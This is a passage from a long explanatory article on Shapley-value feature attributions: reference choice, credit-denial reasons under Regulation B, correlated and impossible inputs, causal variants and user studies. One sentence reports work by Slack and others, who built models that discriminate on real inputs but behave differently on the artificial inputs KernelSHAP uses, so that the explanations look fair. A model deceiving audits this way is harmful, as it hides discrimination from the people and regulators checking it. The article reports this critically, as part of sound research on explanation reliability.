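Choosing references with a different output does not always solve the problem. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a counterexample for Baseline Shapley, the method behind pairwise attributions. Its numbers can be restated as bills from a hypothetical transport company that charges subscribers a flat $10 and everyone else $20 per ride. One customer has a subscription and took one ride, so she pays $10. Another did neither, so he pays nothing.

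| Order | Subscription adds | Ride adds |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription, then ride | $10 | $0 |
| Ride, then subscription | −$10 | $20 |
| Average | $0 | $10 |

The attribution assigns the whole difference to the ride. Yet the subscriber would have paid $10 whether or not she took it, so the obvious answer to why she paid more is that she has a subscription. The subscription's share is zero because it adds $10 to the bill when it is added before the ride and saves $10 when it is added after. Clustering the references cannot separate these effects, since there is only one reference. The analyst would have to show the bills for all four combinations of subscription and ride.

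The critics are right about this example, but their standard can be too strict for comparing two people. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have an income and either a guarantor or no debts. The lender rejects Ann, who has no income, no guarantor and no debts, and approves Ben, who has an income, a guarantor and debts. By the logical definition, only income is relevant to Ann's rejection, because without one she would be rejected whether or not she had a guarantor or debts.

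The pairwise attribution gives −5/6 to income, −1/3 to the guarantor and +1/6 to debts. The last two shares are hard to call mistakes, because the lender would reject Ben too if he lost his guarantor, and would approve him again if he then paid off his debts. The logical analysis is right to imply that Ann should concentrate on her income, but someone comparing the two applications could reasonably count the missing guarantor against her and her lack of debts in her favour.

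Létoffé and colleagues also object that a calculation with one reference ignores all inputs that are not blends of the two being compared, although those inputs can affect which features are relevant. They conclude that Baseline Shapley is well defined only when every feature has two possible values and the reference differs from the input in every feature. This is an odd use of "well defined", since the method gives a definite result for any pair of inputs. For a question about houses A and D, it is also an advantage that the price of a ten-room house does not affect the answer.

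### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues would keep Shapley's rule. They blame the payoffs to which SHAP applies it and propose different ones. In their main proposal, a group of features has a payoff of 1 if fixing its values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always get zero, and relevant features always get a positive share. In the model with the switch, the shares become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. On the transport bill, the subscription gets 1 and the ride gets 0.

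These scores can be much harder to compute than ordinary SHAP values, so Létoffé and colleagues also tried a change that needs less computation. They replace the model with a function that records only whether the output matches the output for the original input, and then run SHAP on this function. For 112 inputs to six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. But the trees came from an earlier paper on the failings of Shapley values, and Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that the modified version offers no guarantee. For the model with the switch, it would only reverse the signs, leaving the irrelevant feature with −1/8.

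Other responses also keep Shapley's rule but change what it divides. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) adds scores based on the Banzhaf index, a related measure of voting power. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, suggests that its Shapley-based measures could avoid SHAP's drawbacks. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva still present the corrected scores as the replacement for SHAP in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026).

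For numerical scores, the corrected method needs a tolerance, because almost any change in a house alters its price slightly. Suppose rooms can be only 2 or 4 and the grade only 1 or 3, as on house A's street. A group of features has a payoff of 1 if holding those features at A's values keeps the price within the tolerance of A's 160.

| Tolerance (thousands of dollars) | Rooms | Grade |
|---|---|---|
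| 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a tolerance of 40, both features must stay fixed. With 60, fixing the grade is enough, because the price then cannot fall below 110. With 90, fixing either feature is enough. As with the buyer's target price, equal scores can mean that both features are necessary or that either is sufficient.

The corrected scores also sum to 1, whatever the difference in price. They measure which features keep house A's price close to 160, so the owner of house D cannot learn from them how much of the $110,000 gap comes from rooms.

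## Which reference to use: the case of declined credit applicants

In the United States, a lender's choice of reference has legal consequences because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule's statement that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

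In its Official Interpretations of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored (*Comment for 1002.9*). The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see why it matters. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

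For refusals based on a score, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons:

- Find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score".
- Find the factors on which they fall furthest below the average for all applicants.

Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

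The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026, but apparently not on this point. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the April rule's core changes, which concern neutral policies that harm protected groups, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programs. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, the May rule drops denial reasons from the data that lenders report about small businesses, which is separate from what they tell applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov, who consulted the official text that September, still describe both comparisons in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026).

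The two comparisons can produce different reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for payment history, utilization (the share of her available credit that the applicant is using) and file age (how long she has had credit):

| | Payment history | Utilization | File age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 50 | 40 | 20 | 110 |
| Average of all applicants | 70 | 45 | 25 | 140 |

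The declined applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points on utilization when she is compared with applicants who just passed, and 30 points on payment history when she is compared with all applicants. A lender could lawfully list either factor first.

For an additive scorecard like this one, the shortfalls are exactly the pairwise attributions averaged over the reference group. When features interact, points can't be assigned to each factor separately, and the CFPB's two methods no longer have a single obvious meaning. Shapley values are one way to extend the methods to such models.

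As in the Lending Club example, a comparison with all applicants includes other people the lender refused. If a lender refuses most people, an applicant who narrowly fails may score above the average. The shares would then sum to a positive number, although she is asking why she was refused.

### Four kinds of reference

Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, discuss four kinds of reference for a declined applicant. Each fits a different question:

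| Reference | Question |
|---|---|
| The best or nearly the best value of every feature | How does she differ from an ideal applicant? |
| The median of every feature | How does she differ from someone typical in every respect? |
| The nearest point the model would accept | What is the smallest change that would have been enough? |
| The nearest such point that differs only in features she can change | What is the smallest change she could have made herself? |

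They describe the first as common practice and medians as arguably more reasonable. The nearest accepted point is the most favourable to the applicant, but it depends on a decision boundary the lender estimated from data. It also differs from person to person, which makes the policy harder to explain to customers. Nair and colleagues recommend none of the four, since their formula works with every reference.

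The fourth option is useful for advice but risky for a legal notice. If the reference keeps the applicant's credit history because she cannot change it, the lender would leave credit history out of the notice even if it was the main reason for the refusal.

The case study uses simulated data on 50,000 credit-card customers. A neural network predicts the risk of default within 18 months, and the lender declines anyone whose risk exceeds 25%. The reference has every feature at its 75th percentile and a predicted risk of 1.6%. For each of two declined applicants, the table splits the gap in log-odds from this reference among the features.

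| Group of features | Applicant 1 (risk 29.4%) | Applicant 2 (risk 85.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Balance | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilization | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

The attribution points to a short credit history and several inquiries for Applicant 1, and to late payments and then a short credit history for Applicant 2. For Applicant 1, it explains why her risk is 29.4% rather than 1.6%, but she needed only 25% to be approved. In log-odds, the threshold is −1.10 and she is at −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. The attribution divides a gap of 3.24, about 93% of which lies on the approved side of the threshold. Having fewer inquiries would probably have been enough, but nobody could tell that from a list that puts credit age first with 59%.

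The shares also depend on how features are grouped. Several of the model's ten features measure nearly the same thing. When Nair and colleagues computed a share for each feature separately, Applicant 2's three measures of late payment received 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, and credit age ranked third with 1.57. When the three measures are treated as one player, they receive 4.48 and clearly rank first. Their joint share is slightly less than the sum of their separate shares because they now join all at once.

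### One applicant, two leading reasons

Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov test how much the reference matters when it must be an applicant who narrowly passed. They simulate credit files with six blocks of related features, such as revolving credit (mostly credit cards) and delinquency (late payments). Because they wrote the formula for default, they know each applicant's true risk. A model made of decision trees declines the riskiest 20%, and the references come from applicants whose log-odds of default are at most 0.3 below the cut-off.

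Two rules each select 50 references per declined applicant. The score-band rule draws them at random from this near-passing group. The proximity rule takes the ones who most often end up in the same leaf as the applicant. A leaf is one of the final groups into which a decision tree sorts people.

Switching from one rule to the other changed the block with the largest share for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice among near-passing references mattered much more than the model's errors. The averages don't show most of these changes. Delinquency's mean share fell only from 0.85 to 0.74, partly because the largest block changed from delinquency to revolving credit for some applicants and the opposite way for others.

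Sudjianto and Burakov describe an applicant who has an account at least 90 days past due, was last delinquent a month ago, and uses 53% of her credit limit.

| | Applicant | Score-band references | Proximity references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Average credit limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
| Any account 30 or more days past due | Yes | 54% | 100% |
| Average number of accounts 90 or more days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
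| Average age of oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |

Her score gap, in log-odds, is almost the same against both groups, but the shares are very different:

| Block | Share against score-band references | Share against proximity references |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| File age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
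| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Score gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The score-band references use as much of their credit as she does, but nearly half of them have no late payments, so delinquency accounts for more than the whole gap. The proximity references have all paid late and still passed. She differs from them mainly in using twice as large a share of her available credit.

The choice of reference also changes which reasons appear in the notice. Revolving credit has a negative share against the score-band references, so a notice based on them would not mention it. She could reduce her balance, but she cannot undo last month's late payment. That makes the second explanation more useful to her, though no more accurate. It may also lead her to expect too much from reducing her balance, since she is at least 1.46 above the cut-off and revolving credit's share is only 1.14.

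The notice based on the score-band references could instead list file age as the second reason, although her oldest account is more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built their formula so that young files lower the risk when utilization is above about 18%. Many score-band references have young files and high utilization, so they get this reduction, but she does not. File age's share is correct for the model, and Regulation B would require a lender to disclose file age if it were a principal reason, even if it baffled her.

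Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because her shares changed the most among those who switched from delinquency to revolving credit, so most changes are smaller. The 32% also comes from simulated applicants and could be quite different for a real lender.

The score-band rule is closer than the proximity rule to Regulation B's first comparison, which uses the average of everyone who narrowly passed. The proximity rule uses only part of that group. A lender that adopted the proximity rule might have trouble showing that its results were substantially similar when the leading reason differs for a third of refusals. In two working manuscripts from September 2026, cited by Sudjianto and Burakov, Sudjianto examines how such measures of similarity change the group of passing references.

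### Why balance, limit and utilization stay together

Utilization is the balance divided by the limit. If the analyst replaced a reference's balance with this applicant's $16,229 but kept the reference's limit and utilization, the three numbers would usually be inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by switching the whole revolving block at once.

A single share for revolving credit gives a vaguer reason. A positive share could mean that the balance is too high, the limit too low or the utilization too high, and the notice has to describe the scored factor accurately. Here the proximity references have a similar average limit and half the balance, which points to utilization, but this is an inference from the averages, since the attribution does not separate the three.

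### A share of the gap and evidence about default

Sudjianto and Burakov's main subject is a different quantity, conditional weight of evidence. It measures how much a block tells the lender about default once the lender knows everything else in the file:

Wⱼ(x) = log-odds of default given the whole file − log-odds of default given the file without block j

Suppose that 10% of people who match an applicant on everything except revolving credit will default, and that taking her revolving credit into account raises the figure to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the evidence from her revolving credit is log 2.25 = 0.81. Leaving out revolving credit means averaging over the balances and limits that such people actually have, which gives the 10%, rather than setting the balance to zero.

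This differs from the ordinary weight of evidence in credit scoring, which gives everyone in a category the same value. But low credit utilization is less reassuring when the rest of the file already shows that someone pays on time.

Conditional evidence also differs from a share of the score gap. Suppose a file records the same missed payment twice. Neither record adds evidence, because the other already reveals the missed payment. But if the model adds risk for both, each record gets a share of the gap when the applicant is compared with someone who paid on time. Conditional evidence therefore need not sum to anything useful. For the declined applicants in the simulation, the blocks' values summed to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, while the evidence in the whole file was between 1.39 and 1.58. Averaging over the order in which the lender learns about the blocks makes the values sum to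 the total, as it does for the food stall.

For the applicant with the recent delinquency, the true evidence is 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, whichever references the lender uses. The score-band rule also ranks delinquency first, but this agreement is not a reason to prefer that rule. The evidence comes from comparing her with people who share the rest of her file, most of whom may not have been approved. It shows which block is most informative about whether she will default, not why she scored lower than particular people who were approved.

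One could combine the two ideas by taking the evidence from her revolving credit and subtracting the evidence that a reference's revolving credit would supply in her file. The risk without the revolving credit block appears in both terms and cancels. If the lender estimates the evidence from its own model, the result is the change in the model's score when revolving credit is the last block switched from the reference's values to hers. Shapley's rule already includes that change in its average, so the subtraction doesn't independently check the references.

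Conditional evidence is still useful for judging whether a model relies on informative features, but lenders must estimate it. The best general method in the simulation had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 in log-odds, with a model that fitted well. Lenders also usually see defaults only among people they lent to. For currently declined applicants, restricting the population to people an earlier policy had approved changed the true evidence by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

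### Proposals for one principled reference

Some researchers prefer to derive the reference from the model instead of leaving the choice to the analyst. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Cosimo Izzo and three colleagues to place the reference on the decision boundary, so that the shares explain how far an input is from the other decision. Because many inputs lie on the boundary, Izzo and colleagues pick out a single constructed point by assuming that the output moves in only one direction as each feature increases. This point may not resemble anyone in the data.

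Hentschel also fixes the reference's score, but at the model's average prediction. His references are real cases whose individual predictions are close to that average. To find 100 of them, his program takes the 100 cases nearest the average prediction, then shifts the selection toward higher or lower predictions until its mean is as close to the average as possible. Ordinary SHAP also starts from the average prediction, but it averages over references that include very high and very low scores. Hentschel's method uses no random sampling, so repeated runs with the same model and data give the same references.

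Fixing the reference's score settles the size of the gap but not its division. The house with 3 rooms and grade 2 costs 100, the average price on house A's street, but so would a house with 10 rooms and grade 0:

| Reference costing 100 | Rooms | Grade | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rooms, grade 2 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 60 |
| 10 rooms, grade 0 | −105 | 165 | 60 |

Hentschel finds the same problem in a simulation with two features. A constructed reference with the right prediction gave the features average values of 1.68 and −1.62 over a million inputs. About 100 observed cases with the right average prediction gave them 0.62 and −0.56. He prefers the second result because the constructed point is in a sparse part of the data. Using real cases is a sensible safeguard, but few of them may be near the chosen score. On house A's street, the closest pair is B and C, whose average is 95 rather than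 100.

Hentschel calls his reference canonical, but only for explaining why a prediction differs from the average. To explain why a case received one decision rather than the other, he recommends comparing it with observed cases near the decision boundary. His two proposals resemble Regulation B's two comparisons, since one starts from the average prediction for all applicants and the other from people close to the cut-off. However, Hentschel's boundary group includes cases on both sides, whereas the regulation's near-passing group includes only applicants who passed.

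For a refusal, this is a good argument for using near-passing references rather than ideal or average ones. It doesn't settle the dispute over the applicant with the recent delinquency, because both of her reference groups come from the same narrow band of scores. Hentschel's rule would represent everyone in the band in proportion to their numbers, which is close to the score-band rule. An applicant who asks why she failed when others with late payments passed is asking a narrower question.

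### What could favour one rule

Attributions that sum exactly are not evidence for any of these references. In Hentschel's experiment with handwritten digits, the attributions summed correctly for all five backgrounds he tried, including a single black image. Sudjianto and Burakov say that an exact sum shows only that the shares account for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate.

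Better evidence would show whether a rule serves the purpose of the explanation. If the purpose is to comply with Regulation B, a lender can start with an additive model, where the official comparisons are unambiguous, and check how often a proposed rule selects the same principal reasons as those comparisons. If the purpose is to help people get credit later, the lender could record how many applicants who act on the reasons they receive are approved when they reapply. The proximity rule might do better on the second test and worse on the first.

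A lender can also check whether it has enough suitable references. When Sudjianto and Burakov applied their method to real home-equity credit files, the near-passing group contained only 45 to 76 people, and they drew 30 references per applicant from it. With so few candidates, a lender may be unable to find the similar references its rule requires. Reporting the number of references, their average score and their main features would let a reviewer spot this.

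Refitting the model is another check. With the references held fixed, models from two other software libraries gave the same leading reason as the original for 94 to 97% of declined applicants. But 13 to 22% of the original references no longer passed under the new models. A lender that tests only the attributions would miss this change in its references.

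## Correlated features, impossible inputs and causes

Even a suitable reference can cause trouble when features depend on one another. Large houses usually have more bathrooms than small ones, for example. To find the payoff of a group of known features, the analyst has to fill in the others, and there are two ways to do this:

- Independent replacement takes the missing values from the references, whatever the known values are. Pairwise attributions work this way. Researchers also call it interventional or marginal replacement.
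- Conditional replacement takes the missing values only from cases that share the known values. Researchers also call it observational replacement.

Independent replacement may give a six-bedroom house the single bathroom of a cottage, while conditional replacement draws the number of bathrooms from other six-bedroom houses. On house A's street, rooms and grade are independent, so both methods give the same result.

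### A hiring model that uses only sex

Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a model that advises a moving company on whom to hire. The model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 10% | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 0 |
| Man, not a good lifter | 40% | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 1 |

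The average score is 0.9, so a man who lifts well scores 0.1 above average. With conditional replacement, learning that he lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Learning his sex first has the same effect. Whichever feature comes first gets 0.1, so each gets 0.05 on average. With independent replacement, learning that he lifts well doesn't change the expected score, because 90% of the references are still men, so sex gets the full 0.1 and lifting gets 0.

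Merrick and Taly object that the conditional result hides the model's bias by suggesting that lifting matters as much as sex. They prove that independent replacement gives zero to any feature the model ignores, whatever the reference group. Switching such a feature never changes a blend's score, so the feature gets zero in every pairwise attribution and in the average over references. Conditional replacement can give ignored features a nonzero share. When Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, conditional replacement also gave shares to the other seven.

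Some researchers consider this an advantage. Sarpong and Commey explain that independent replacement measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to take its reference value, while conditional replacement measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. An auditor may need the second measure to find out whether a model that isn't given an applicant's race relies on something closely associated with it, such as the neighbourhood.

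Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. For a lending model, they set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, starting with the features that the attribution ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from independent replacement. This was almost guaranteed because the model was linear in log-odds, so each feature's independent share was exactly the change from setting that feature to its average.

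Chen and colleagues' other test favoured conditional replacement. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional replacement ranked more of the 40 near the top than independent replacement did. The model tended to use only one gene from a correlated group, so independent replacement, which is faithful to the model, missed some of the true causes. When they used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, independent replacement spread the credit too.

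Independent replacement is better suited than conditional replacement to explaining why one input scores higher than another. Conditional replacement keeps only cases that match the explained input on the known features, so it drops the single reference input as soon as a feature on which the two inputs differ becomes known.

Conditional replacement can also miss differences between models. Suppose one model recommends all good lifters, another recommends only male good lifters, and none of the women in the data are good lifters. The models agree on everyone in the data, so conditional replacement gives both the same shares for a man who lifts well, 0.028 for sex and 0.472 for lifting. Independent replacement gives sex a share of 0 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, because it evaluates the models on a woman who lifts well, which is the case an auditor would want to test.

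### Combinations that cannot exist

The data include no woman who lifts well, but one could apply. Other blends are impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Suppose the explained input is (2, 3, 6) and the reference is (1, 1, 1). Taking the first two features from the input and the third from the reference gives (2, 3, 1), which is impossible because 2 × 3 is 6, not 1. The other five blends of these two inputs are also impossible.

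The training data cannot show a model what to do with such inputs, so its answers may be arbitrary. Even sensible models can disagree about them. One model might return the third feature and another might multiply the first two. They give the same score for every real input, but the pairwise attributions divide the gap of 5 very differently:

| Model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
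| Returns feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Multiplies features 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Both rows accurately describe which inputs the formula uses. A developer might care about this, but someone who only wants to know how two cases differ may not. Someone could also exploit the fact that a model can give any output on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair.

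Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs, but its results depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the records for house A's street list the grade twice under different names. The prices stay the same, but the conditional shares of house A's lead over the average change:

| Features listed | Rooms | Grade | Copy of grade |
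|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms and grade | 22.5 | 37.5 | – |
| Rooms, grade and the copy | 23.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

Rooms now have the largest share, which rises slightly because they come before both grade columns in a third of the orders instead of half. Two audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different main reasons for a score. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and independent replacement "a catch-22".

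Conditional replacement also needs enough matching cases. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if none of an input's values occurs elsewhere in the data, each value matches only that input. The first feature in any ordering then gets the whole gap, so averaging over orderings gives all features equal shares, even those that matter little. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the shares then depend on how close the values must be to count as a match.

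### Keeping blends possible

Choosing a reference similar to the input reduces the problem, because fewer features differ and the blends are closer to real inputs. If the reference for (2, 3, 6) is (2, 4, 8), the only impossible blends are (2, 3, 8) and (2, 4, 6), and the third feature in each is off by 2. Switching the second and third features together, as with a lender's block of balance, limit and utilization, removes both blends. But if the reference is (1, 1, 1), all three features would have to switch together to avoid impossible blends, and their joint share would be the whole gap in score.

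Another fix is to recalculate the third feature in every blend instead of giving it its own share. The shares are then the same for both models, 2 for the first feature and 3 for the second, because the models give the same output on every real input.

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) applies the same principle to databases. It looks for rules such as "age determines life stage" and excludes combinations of values that break them. In one example, a lender rejects a 35-year-old applicant. KernelSHAP gives the largest share, 0.23, to his life stage, partly because it scores impossible applicants who are 35 but whose life stage is "older". RelShap sets the life stage to "middle" whenever it fixes the age at 35. Life stage then gets zero and age gets the largest share, though Lee and colleagues note that a feature determined by another will not always get zero.

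They also tested RelShap on a model that depended only on age for real applicants. For impossible applicants, the model also added an arbitrary amount based on life stage, which they made larger and larger.

| Method | Feature groups that led to a broken rule | Which feature had the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% | Life stage increasingly often as the amount grew |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% | Life stage for a substantial fraction of applicants |
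| ManifoldShap, which keeps blends close to the observed data | 5.1% | Life stage for a substantial fraction of applicants |
| RelShap | 0% | Always age |

The test penalises methods for using impossible inputs, so RelShap's success follows from its design. The results for conditional SHAP are more informative because they show that estimated conditional distributions can still produce impossible inputs.

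The problem seems to be common in practice. On datasets where Lee and colleagues enforced only rules in which some features determine others, standard methods broke a rule for 64 to 74% of feature groups on average. Applying the rules often changed which features ranked highest, but the new explanations are not necessarily better, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether people preferred them. They also warn that a program may find false rules in small datasets.

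One version of RelShap traces each row back to the original database records. If only one applicant is 35, knowing his age identifies him, and the program then fills in his employment and transactions. Age gets the whole score gap whenever it comes first in the ordering, only because nobody else in the data is 35. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with rare values. RelShap also needs a pool of references, because a single 63-year-old reference's age can't validly be combined with the life stage "middle".

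### What the model used and what made two people differ

Someone who asks why one applicant outscores another may want to know which inputs the model used, or what real-world causes led to the difference. Pairwise attributions show which inputs the model used, but they can be misleading about the real-world causes.

Suppose a model's score equals income in thousands of dollars, and a degree raises income by $20,000. Maya has a degree and scores 70. Leo has no degree and scores 40. The pairwise attribution gives all 30 points of the gap to income and none to the degree, because the model doesn't use the degree. But if Leo had a degree and everything else that affects his income stayed the same, he would earn $60,000 and score 60. On a causal account, the degree therefore explains 20 points of the gap, and whatever else affects their incomes explains the other 10.

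Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use conditional replacement but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Suppose half of all applicants have degrees, with average incomes of 65 for graduates and 45 for everyone else. Starting from the overall average of 55, Maya's degree raises her expected score to 65, and her income then raises it to 70. Leo's lack of a degree lowers his expected score to 45, and his income lowers it to 40. Subtracting his shares from hers gives the degree 20 and income 10. (Subtraction is safe here because nothing interacts.)

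The method works with partial causal knowledge. If the analyst knows only that age comes before education, the method gives equal weight to every order that puts age before education. It also handles duplicates better than ordinary conditional replacement. If the analyst declares the copy of a house's grade to be an effect of the original, the copy gets zero, rooms get 23.3 and grade gets 36.7. These differ slightly from the shares without the copy, 22.5 and 37.5, because grade now comes before rooms in two of the three allowed orders instead of half. Analysts can also put effects before causes, which would give the whole gap between Maya and Leo to income again.

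Using census data, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value for the model's overall accuracy, but the largest asymmetric one, because sex helps predict many of the later features. To read the asymmetric value as a causal effect of sex, one must assume that these associations are causal.

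Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, avoid that assumption by setting features instead of observing them. Setting a feature changes the features it causes but not the ones that cause it. They usually average over all orders, so the degree gets 20 points when it comes first and none when income comes first, which averages to 10. Their method can also separate direct from indirect effects, which would show that all 10 points come through income.

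Setting a feature to a value and observing that value give different answers when two features have a common cause. Suppose a degree has no effect on income, and the two are correlated only because rich parents help with both. Giving Leo a degree would not change his income, so causal Shapley values give the degree zero. Ordinary conditional replacement still gives it 10, and asymmetric values give it 20 if the analyst wrongly treats the degree as a cause of income.

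Heskes and colleagues also criticise asymmetric values for being sensitive to causal links that have no effect. Suppose a model returns 1 if two independent coins land differently and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 is 1/2 above average, and each coin gets 1/4. If the analyst says that the first coin comes before the second, the asymmetric values give 0 to the first and 1/2 to the second, even though neither coin affects the other. Kumar and colleagues similarly object that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

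### Dividing the gap along a causal graph

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit for the gap between two individuals to the links in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, instead of to the features. Between Maya and Leo, 20 points flow from the degree to income, 10 from other influences to income, and all 30 from income to the score. Income doesn't have to share its 30 points with the degree, because the degree's 20 points describe an earlier stage of the same process.

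| Method | Degree | Income | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise attribution | 0 | 30 | None |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 20 | 10 | Which features come before others, as far as known |
| Causal Shapley values | 10 | 20 | A partial causal order, and which groups of features have unobserved common causes |
| Shapley Flow | 20 | 30 | A complete causal graph and a model of how each feature depends on its causes |

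The requirements for causal Shapley values are those of the practical version, which the R and Python package *shapr* (2025) also offers. The two Shapley Flow figures add up to more than the gap because the degree's 20 points also pass through income.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on two people in a health survey, aged 40 and 35, using a model that predicts mortality. Independent replacement gives the older person's age a share of 0.10 and asymmetric values give it 0.16, but conditional replacement gives it −0.26, as if being older were protective. This happens because the older person's magnesium level is typical of someone even older than 40. When magnesium comes first, learning the person's actual age lowers the expected age and therefore the predicted risk. This is correct as a statement about information, but it is a very poor answer to why this person scores higher than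 the 35-year-old.

In tests with linear models, Shapley Flow recovered all direct and indirect effects without error, but Wang and colleagues gave it the same causal graph that defined the correct answers. They describe their graph for the health survey as an oversimplification. The main uncertainty in real comparisons is therefore whether the causal graph is correct.

### Newer causal comparisons

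Later work often needs even more detail. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) relies on a structural causal model, which has a graph and an equation for every feature. That model would support statements like "high family income increased acceptance probability by 10%". The equations can come from expert knowledge or from data, and an error in them could change the answer even if the predictive model is known exactly.

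*What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) compares two causal models and divides the change in a result among the components that changed. It proves that a component's shares for single events average to its share for the whole population of events. Merrick and Taly have a similar averaging result, but they average over the references rather than over the cases being explained.

*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) compares a single unit at two times and separates changes in its inputs from changes in the mechanism that produces its outcome. Suppose house D gains two rooms while all prices rise by 10%, and its price goes from 50 to 88. The rooms add 30 at the old prices or 33 at the new ones, so their Shapley share is the average, 31.5. The general price rise gets the remaining 6.5. A pairwise attribution with a fixed model cannot make this distinction. The distinction would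 also matter if Maya and Leo lived in cities where a degree affects pay differently.

A model may predict an outcome from features that do not cause it, such as a disease from its symptoms, and causal knowledge does not change that. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) examines a model that predicts X from M and Y, neither of which causes X. Causal SHAP correctly reduces Y's share to zero, but M's share rises from 0.219 to 0.357 because the shares must still sum to the difference in scores and M is the only feature left. In the medical example, Shapley values can correctly show that a symptom raised a patient's score even though it did not cause her disease.

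## Whether people understand and can use the explanations

Researchers can compute monotonicity rates and counterfactual-ability without showing an explanation to anyone. To find out whether the owner of house D learns why house A is worth more, they have to show her the shares and then test what she knows. Most user studies of Shapley explanations instead measure outcomes such as how clear people find an explanation, how confident they feel, or whether they make better decisions.

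### Reading a SHAP chart

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists use two explanation tools, the SHAP software package and a tool that displays a generalized additive model (GAM), whose score is a sum of curves, one for each feature. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built such problems into a task about predicting who earns more than $50,000. They watched 11 data scientists use one of the tools and then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience.

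On average, the 11 participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In one of the problems, 10% of the high earners had a false age of 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only 4 participants became suspicious. Another noticed the jump, could not explain it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it.

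The survey asked people what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction. Only 5.6% described it accurately, and 16.4% got it partly right. Another 23.4% repeated the axis label, and 54.6% did not understand it. Many thought the numbers were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Someone who mistakes a share for a prediction is unlikely to ask which reference it is measured from.

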